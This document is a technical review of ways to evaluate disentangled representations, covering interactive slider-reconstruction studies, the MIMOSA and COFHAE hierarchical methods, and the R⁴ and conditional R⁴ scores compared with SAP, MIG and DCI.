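The agreement percentage caused the most complaints. Eight of the ten students said at least once that it did not match how similar the images looked. The percentage measures overlap, so a small shift in a thin line lowers it sharply. If a vertical stroke 4 pixels wide is one pixel too far to the right, it and the target stroke share 3 of the 5 columns they cover together, so agreement is 60% and the question remains unsolved. Ross and colleagues suggest using measures designed to imitate human perception, or setting a separate threshold for each image.

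Dang and colleagues hid the percentage in *GANSlider*, where people rebuilt faces generated by a network called StyleGAN2 and decided for themselves when to click "done" or "skip". With ordinary sliders, people typically tried them one by one from the top, and at first they often moved away from the target while finding out what each slider did. Hiding the percentage prevents the crudest kind of hill-climbing, but completion then depends on the user's own judgement instead of a fixed standard.

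Li and colleagues also left out similarity feedback when they compared their LatentGandr interface with *GANSlider* in 2026. LatentGandr divides the space of possible images into neighbourhoods and finds the main directions of variation within each one. Users pick a neighbourhood from a map of thumbnails, then refine the image on grids of previews. Fifteen university students each recreated six pictures of wild animals with both interfaces, using eight dimensions in each. Accuracy was similar, but participants needed more actions and more time with LatentGandr. Some of its images looked closer to the target than their measured distance implied, a mismatch that the MNIST students had also complained about. Participants still asked for a similarity percentage, so people seem to want this feedback even though it tempts them to stop looking.

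The task also needs instances that a person can compare quickly, and Ross and colleagues expect that audio, text and medical records would require some adaptation. The survey *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) lists the task as one to use alongside other evaluation methods, especially on real-world data. The task cannot evaluate embeddings, which turn an instance into numbers but cannot turn the numbers back into an instance, so moving a slider would produce nothing to look at.

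Finally, Ross and colleagues worried about models with tens or hundreds of dimensions, but Dang and colleagues saw people struggle with ten or fewer. Each additional slider added about 23 seconds to a task and cut the odds of a higher interpretability rating by about a third. Accuracy also fell. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders, though they note that people could probably handle more if the dimensions were more interpretable. Everyone started with the fewest sliders and worked up to the most, so fatigue may have contributed, though practice should have helped with the later tasks.

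One way to handle many dimensions is to show only some of them. Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo (2025), in *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI*, propose a similar game in which a user turns one image into another on a grid of previews. They trained β-VAEs with 4 to 64 dimensions on MNIST and other datasets. When a model has many dimensions, they display only those that change the image most. They suggest using people's performance in the game to choose how many dimensions a model should have, but had not yet run the user studies. Ross and colleagues propose letting users label or group sliders. Given the limits of working memory, they doubt that anyone could understand a representation with 100 dimensions unless the model is built so that only a few matter at a time.

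## Hierarchical disentanglement: the framework, the algorithms and the R⁴ scores

Ross and Doshi-Velez describe a model with many dimensions in total, only a few of which apply to any one instance. They arrange the dimensions in a tree, which they call a dimension hierarchy.

### Sliders that come and go

Ross and Doshi-Velez compare a dimension hierarchy to an interface where some sliders appear only when a radio button is on a particular setting. Those sliders may come with more radio buttons, which reveal further sliders. In the interactive reconstruction studies, by contrast, every slider and radio button stayed on the screen. The hierarchy is a tree, and each node is a group of continuous dimensions with at most one categorical variable, whose value determines which group comes next. An instance follows one path down the tree, and the dimensions along that path are its active dimensions.

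Their Spaceshapes dataset extends dSprites. Each image shows a moon, a star or a ship at some x- and y-position. Moons also have a phase, stars have a shine that varies in sharpness, and ships have an angle. Only ships can have a jet, which varies in length. The tree contains six continuous variables, but a user would see four sliders for a ship with a jet and three for anything else.

Chopsticks is a family of datasets of 64-point line segments that vary in slope, intercept or both. A coin toss determines whether to chop a segment and shift the slope or intercept of its right half. The process can repeat on that half to make a tree of any depth.

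Ross and Doshi-Velez write that showing only some of the dimensions at a time "could significantly improve interpretability" if "the hierarchy itself is comprehensible". They cite the interactive reconstruction paper but didn't test the claim on users. The claim is plausible, given how quickly people struggle as sliders are added. But users would also have to learn which buttons reveal which sliders, and some participants in the MNIST study never noticed the radio buttons.

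### Finding the tree and training on it

An algorithm called MIMOSA infers the tree from unlabelled data. It relies on the fact that instances with the same active dimensions form a surface, with as many dimensions as there are active continuous variables. In the Chopsticks variant where only slope varies, whole segments form a line, because one number describes each of them, and segments chopped once form a plane. The line lies inside the plane, since a whole segment is the same as a chopped one with a shift of zero. MIMOSA works in four steps:

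1. An autoencoder compresses the data, for example from 4,096 pixels to 7 numbers for Spaceshapes. It uses smooth activation functions, because sharp corners in the surfaces would disrupt the next step.
2. Around each point, singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the 40 nearest neighbours spread out.
3. Neighbouring points with similar directions merge into surfaces. Similar surfaces then merge across gaps, and the algorithm discards small leftovers.
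4. The algorithm checks which surfaces enclose which lower-dimensional ones, and builds the tree from the result.

Ordinary clustering would not work here, because two points can be close together and still lie on different surfaces.

A second algorithm, COFHAE, trains a new autoencoder using this tree. The encoder assigns each instance to a path and sets the dimensions off that path to zero, while a penalty keeps these assignments close to MIMOSA's. COFHAE also penalises total correlation, a measure of dependence between dimensions, but only among active dimensions. It trains a discriminator to tell real representations from shuffled ones, shuffling each dimension only among the instances where that dimension is active.

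The usual penalty for dependence between variables would count against a correct representation, because a moon's phase and a ship's angle are never active together and so can't be independent across the whole dataset. COFHAE still assumes that continuous variables are independent once the path is known, which Ross and Doshi-Velez call a major assumption.

### The R⁴ score

To score a representation, Ross and Doshi-Velez check whether each true factor V can be converted into some learned dimension Z and back again without loss. They start from the ordinary coefficient of determination,

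R²(X→Y) = 1 − Σ(f(X) − Y)² / Σ(Ȳ − Y)²

where f predicts Y from X alone and Ȳ is the mean of Y. They fit f with gradient-boosted decision trees and calculate R² on data held out from the fitting. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the mean, and a bad predictor can score below 0. For categorical variables, they use a classifier's accuracy instead. The score for a pair is the geometric mean of the two directions, with negative values set to zero:

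R²(X↔Y) = √( [R²(X→Y)]₊ · [R²(Y→X)]₊ )

The R⁴ score, short for "right-representation R²", takes the best-matching dimension for each factor and averages over factors:

R⁴(V, Z) = (1/|V|) Σᵢ maxⱼ R²(Vᵢ↔Zⱼ)

Suppose V is uniform on [−1, 1] and Z = V². Anyone who knows V can calculate Z exactly, so R²(V→Z) is 1. But if Z = 0.25, for example, V is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, so the best prediction is 0, the mean of V. R²(Z→V) is therefore 0, and so is the geometric mean of the two. The arithmetic mean would be 0.5, even though Z gives no information about the sign of V. If Z = V³ instead, each variable determines the other exactly, so the score is 1. SAP, which fits a straight line, would give this dimension only 0.84.

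R⁴ also differs from SAP and MIG because it ignores the second-best dimension. The table shows the effect for two Gaussian factors, such as a sprite's x- and y-positions, with values calculated from the definitions. "Separate" means one dimension per factor, and "rotated" means the 45-degree mixture, in which changing either dimension moves the sprite diagonally.

| Correlation between factors | Dimensions | SAP | R⁴ |
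|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Separate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Rotated | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | Separate | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | Rotated | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When the factors are correlated, SAP scores the entangled representation higher. In the separate representation, the correlation means that the y-slider also carries a lot of information about x, which lowers the x-slider's SAP score. R⁴ gives the separate dimensions a perfect score in both cases, so Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest it may be useful even without a hierarchy.

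The table also shows two weaknesses of R⁴. It gives 0.5 to a thoroughly mixed pair, so a middling R⁴ score indicates a worse representation than the same SAP score does. When the factors are strongly correlated, R⁴ gives the good and bad representations nearly the same score, partly because the same dimension can be the best match for both factors.

R⁴ also doesn't penalize extra dimensions. A model with five clean dimensions and ninety-five meaningless ones would still score 1, even though a user would have to find the five useful ones among a hundred.

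### The conditional R⁴ score

In a hierarchy, ordinary R⁴ needs some value for inactive variables, usually 0, and this arbitrary choice affects the result. It also penalises differences that Ross and Doshi-Velez consider unimportant. For example, a model of Spaceshapes might have one x-slider for all images, or it might "push down" x-position into separate sliders for moons, stars and ships. It might also "merge up" phase, shine and angle into a single slider whose effect depends on the shape. In each case, a user who has chosen a shape sees the same number of sliders with the same effects.

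The conditional R⁴ score therefore compares variables only where both are active, and allows different dimensions to match a factor in different branches. For a factor V and a group of dimensions g, it calculates

R²_c(V, g) = maxⱼ max{ R²(V↔Zⱼ), Σ w(g′) R²_c(V, g′) }

where Zⱼ runs over the dimensions in g. The first option looks for one dimension in the group that matches V, using only instances where V and g are both active. The second applies when Zⱼ is categorical. It goes down to each group g′ below Zⱼ, finds the best match there, and adds up the results, with each weight w(g′) equal to the share of V's active instances that fall in g′. The overall score starts from the top of the tree and averages over factors.

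Three separate x-sliders each match x perfectly for one shape. The shapes are equally common, so the sum is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. Under ordinary R⁴, if x is centred on 0, each slider scores only 1/3 because it is at 0 for two thirds of the images. The y-sliders also score 1/3. If the other four continuous factors matched perfectly, the average over all six would be 0.78.

Something similar happened with the best COFHAE run on Spaceshapes, which had learned separate position sliders for each shape. Its score rose from 0.79 under ordinary R⁴ to 0.89 under the conditional version. The score for jet length, however, fell from 0.98 to 0.89. Most images have no jet, so the true length and the learned dimension are usually both inactive, and ordinary R⁴ had counted this as successful prediction.

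A β-TCVAE trained on the same images shows the effect of merging up. One of its dimensions closely tracked phase in moons and shine in stars. This counted for little in ordinary R⁴, and the model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.69 with conditioning.

Ross and Doshi-Velez say that these arrangements would look almost identical to a user, apart from some changing labels. This seems right for someone who already knows the model, but someone learning it would have to discover ten sliders if positions were pushed down and only four if the shape-specific variables were merged up. Interactive reconstruction could test whether this difference matters, but nobody seems to have tried it.

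### Results on nine datasets

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the algorithms on Spaceshapes and eight variants of Chopsticks, with five runs on each. They judged MIMOSA's trees by three measures:

- H-error is the number of edits needed to turn the learned tree into the true one, ignoring merge-up and push-down differences.
- Purity is the share of points in each learned leaf that come from its most common true leaf, averaged over leaves with larger ones counting for more.
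- Coverage is the share of training points that MIMOSA keeps.

MIMOSA found the right tree on every dataset except the most complicated Chopsticks variant, which has three levels and lets either slope or intercept vary. On that variant it generally recovered 12 of the 14 nodes. Purity was at least 0.93 on every dataset. Coverage was at least 0.94 except on two of the three-level variants, where it fell to 0.82 and 0.75.

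With these trees, COFHAE had the highest conditional R⁴ on all nine datasets and was near-perfect on the six simplest Chopsticks variants. The other methods included an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, the β-TCVAE and two methods that were given the true structure of the discrete variables. Strengthening the disentanglement penalties often lowered the scores of the methods that used them, as one would expect if those penalties discourage the correct representation.

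An ablation study tested which parts of COFHAE matter, using the two-level Chopsticks variant where both slope and intercept vary. A flat autoencoder scored poorly. Giving it the true tree helped, and so did giving it the path each instance follows. Adding the ordinary total correlation penalty brought no apparent gain, but the conditional penalty brought the score close to that of a model trained on the true factors. The conditional penalty did not achieve this without the path information. Since these models received the true tree and paths, the ablation shows how well COFHAE can perform when MIMOSA's output is correct.

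The comparison favours COFHAE in one respect, because Ross and Doshi-Velez designed the datasets, the algorithms and the main score around the same idea of a hierarchy. The results show that COFHAE can recover this structure where it exists, but provide little evidence of how often it exists. Spaceshapes is also not a very demanding test of hierarchy, since they acknowledge that a flat representation could disentangle everything in it except jet length.

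### Testing the scores themselves

Ross and Doshi-Velez evaluated the scores with the same kind of reasoning as in the interactive reconstruction study, starting from a model with a known answer. They trained an encoder with supervision to reproduce the true tree, paths and factors, reasoning that it should score near the maximum on any good measure. They compared six scores, including SAP, MIG and DCI, on two datasets. The supervised encoder consistently scored near the maximum only on R⁴ and conditional R⁴, though DCI came close. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that DCI might behave much like R⁴ if its predictors used as few dimensions as possible.

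The failure of SAP and MIG shows that a metric can give a low score to a representation that is correct by construction. The success of R⁴ is less surprising, since the encoder learned to match each factor with a dimension and R⁴ measures such matches. The test also covers only the top of the scale, so it can't establish whether a model scoring 0.7 is better than one scoring 0.6, or whether a person would notice the difference.

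### Dependent factors and other kinds of hierarchy

Chen, Dittadi and colleagues introduced another hierarchical benchmark in 2021, *Boxhead*, but used "hierarchical" differently. Their images show a cube in a simple 3D scene, with a coloured square on the cube divided into four smaller squares. The hues of the small squares depend on the overall hue of the large one, and the strength of this dependence differs across three versions of the dataset. They trained 480 models, and those with several layers of latent variables generally disentangled the factors better than those with one.

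Chen, Dittadi and colleagues cite Ross and Doshi-Velez and note that their definition of hierarchy differs. They score their models with DCI, don't discuss R⁴, and call for research on metrics for hierarchical relationships. Conditional R⁴ would not provide such a metric, because every Boxhead factor applies to every image. There are no inactive variables to leave out, and for a flat model the score is the same as R⁴. A model would not score higher for representing how the small squares' hues depend on the large one's. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* proposes a metric for another kind of structure, in which a model represents each object in a scene separately. The metric scores the separation of objects and the separation of each object's properties as different levels.

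Dependence between factors can make disentanglement scores unreliable even without a hierarchy. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024, revised 2026), Almudévar and Ortega constructed four factors with adjustable dependence and representations with adjustable mixing. A perfectly disentangled representation should score 1 however dependent the factors are. MIG, SAP and two other scores never reached their maximum when dependence was highest, and MIG, SAP and DCI's disentanglement part fell short of 1 even with independent factors and no mixing. The highest-dependence case is slightly odd because all four factors are then identical, leaving nothing to disentangle.

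Almudévar and Ortega neither cite nor test R⁴, but their replacement resembles it. They measure sufficiency, the share of the information about a factor that its best dimension captures, and minimality, the share of a dimension's information that concerns its best factor. R⁴ measures roughly the same two things by predicting in both directions. Unlike R⁴, minimality averages over dimensions, which is useful because meaningless dimensions would lower it. In tests on trained models, sufficiency predicted how accurately a classifier could recover factors from a single dimension, and did so more reliably than older scores when factors were dependent. That accuracy is close to what sufficiency already measures, so the result is weaker support than it may seem.

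Researchers also disagree about what a score should do when a representation is entangled and the factors are correlated. Almudévar and Ortega want the score to rise with the correlation. They argue that if banana-shaped fruit is nearly always yellow, a dimension that mixes shape and colour still carries information almost entirely about shape. Joshi and colleagues want the score to depend only on the encoder. They show that MCC, a popular score that pairs factors with dimensions by correlation, approaches 1 for entangled encoders as the factors become more correlated, and they call this a false positive. They didn't test R⁴, but it behaves similarly in the rotated case above, rising from 0.50 to 0.90.

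Joshi and colleagues' position seems better for interpretability. If a slider moves a sprite diagonally, a user who wants to change only x or only y has the same problem whether or not x and y were correlated in the data.

### Noise, real data and identifiability

All nine datasets are synthetic and free of noise. In preliminary experiments, Ross and Doshi-Velez added Gaussian noise to Chopsticks and found that MIMOSA had the most trouble with the simplest surfaces. Noise thickens a line, so the algorithm assigns it two or three dimensions instead of one. Adjusting MIMOSA's settings would help, but the right settings are hard to find without labels. Like the older scores, the R⁴ scores require the true factors, a practical limitation that interactive reconstruction was meant to avoid.

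It also remains unclear when the data determine the hierarchy. Within a group of several continuous variables, the old problem of rotation persists, and COFHAE's results tended to get worse when Ross and Doshi-Velez drew slopes and intercepts from Gaussian distributions. They are more hopeful about the tree itself, based on an argument about description length. Suppose seven eighths of instances need one number and the rest need eight, at 32 bits per number. A flat representation uses eight numbers, or 256 bits, for every instance. A hierarchical one uses an average of 60 bits, plus 1 bit to mark the instance's type. A learner that looked for the shortest description would therefore choose the hierarchy, but this is only an example, and they leave the proof to future work.

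Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) have since proved part of what is missing. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* gives conditions under which unlabelled data determine a hierarchy of discrete variables, even one more complicated than a tree. One condition is that no lowest-level variable's effects on the image are a subset of another's. The paper leaves continuous variables to future work.

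Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest patient records and population genetics as real data that probably have this structure. Language models may be another example. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies a similar rule to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at once. A low-level feature such as "corgi" can be active only if its parent feature, "dog", is active.
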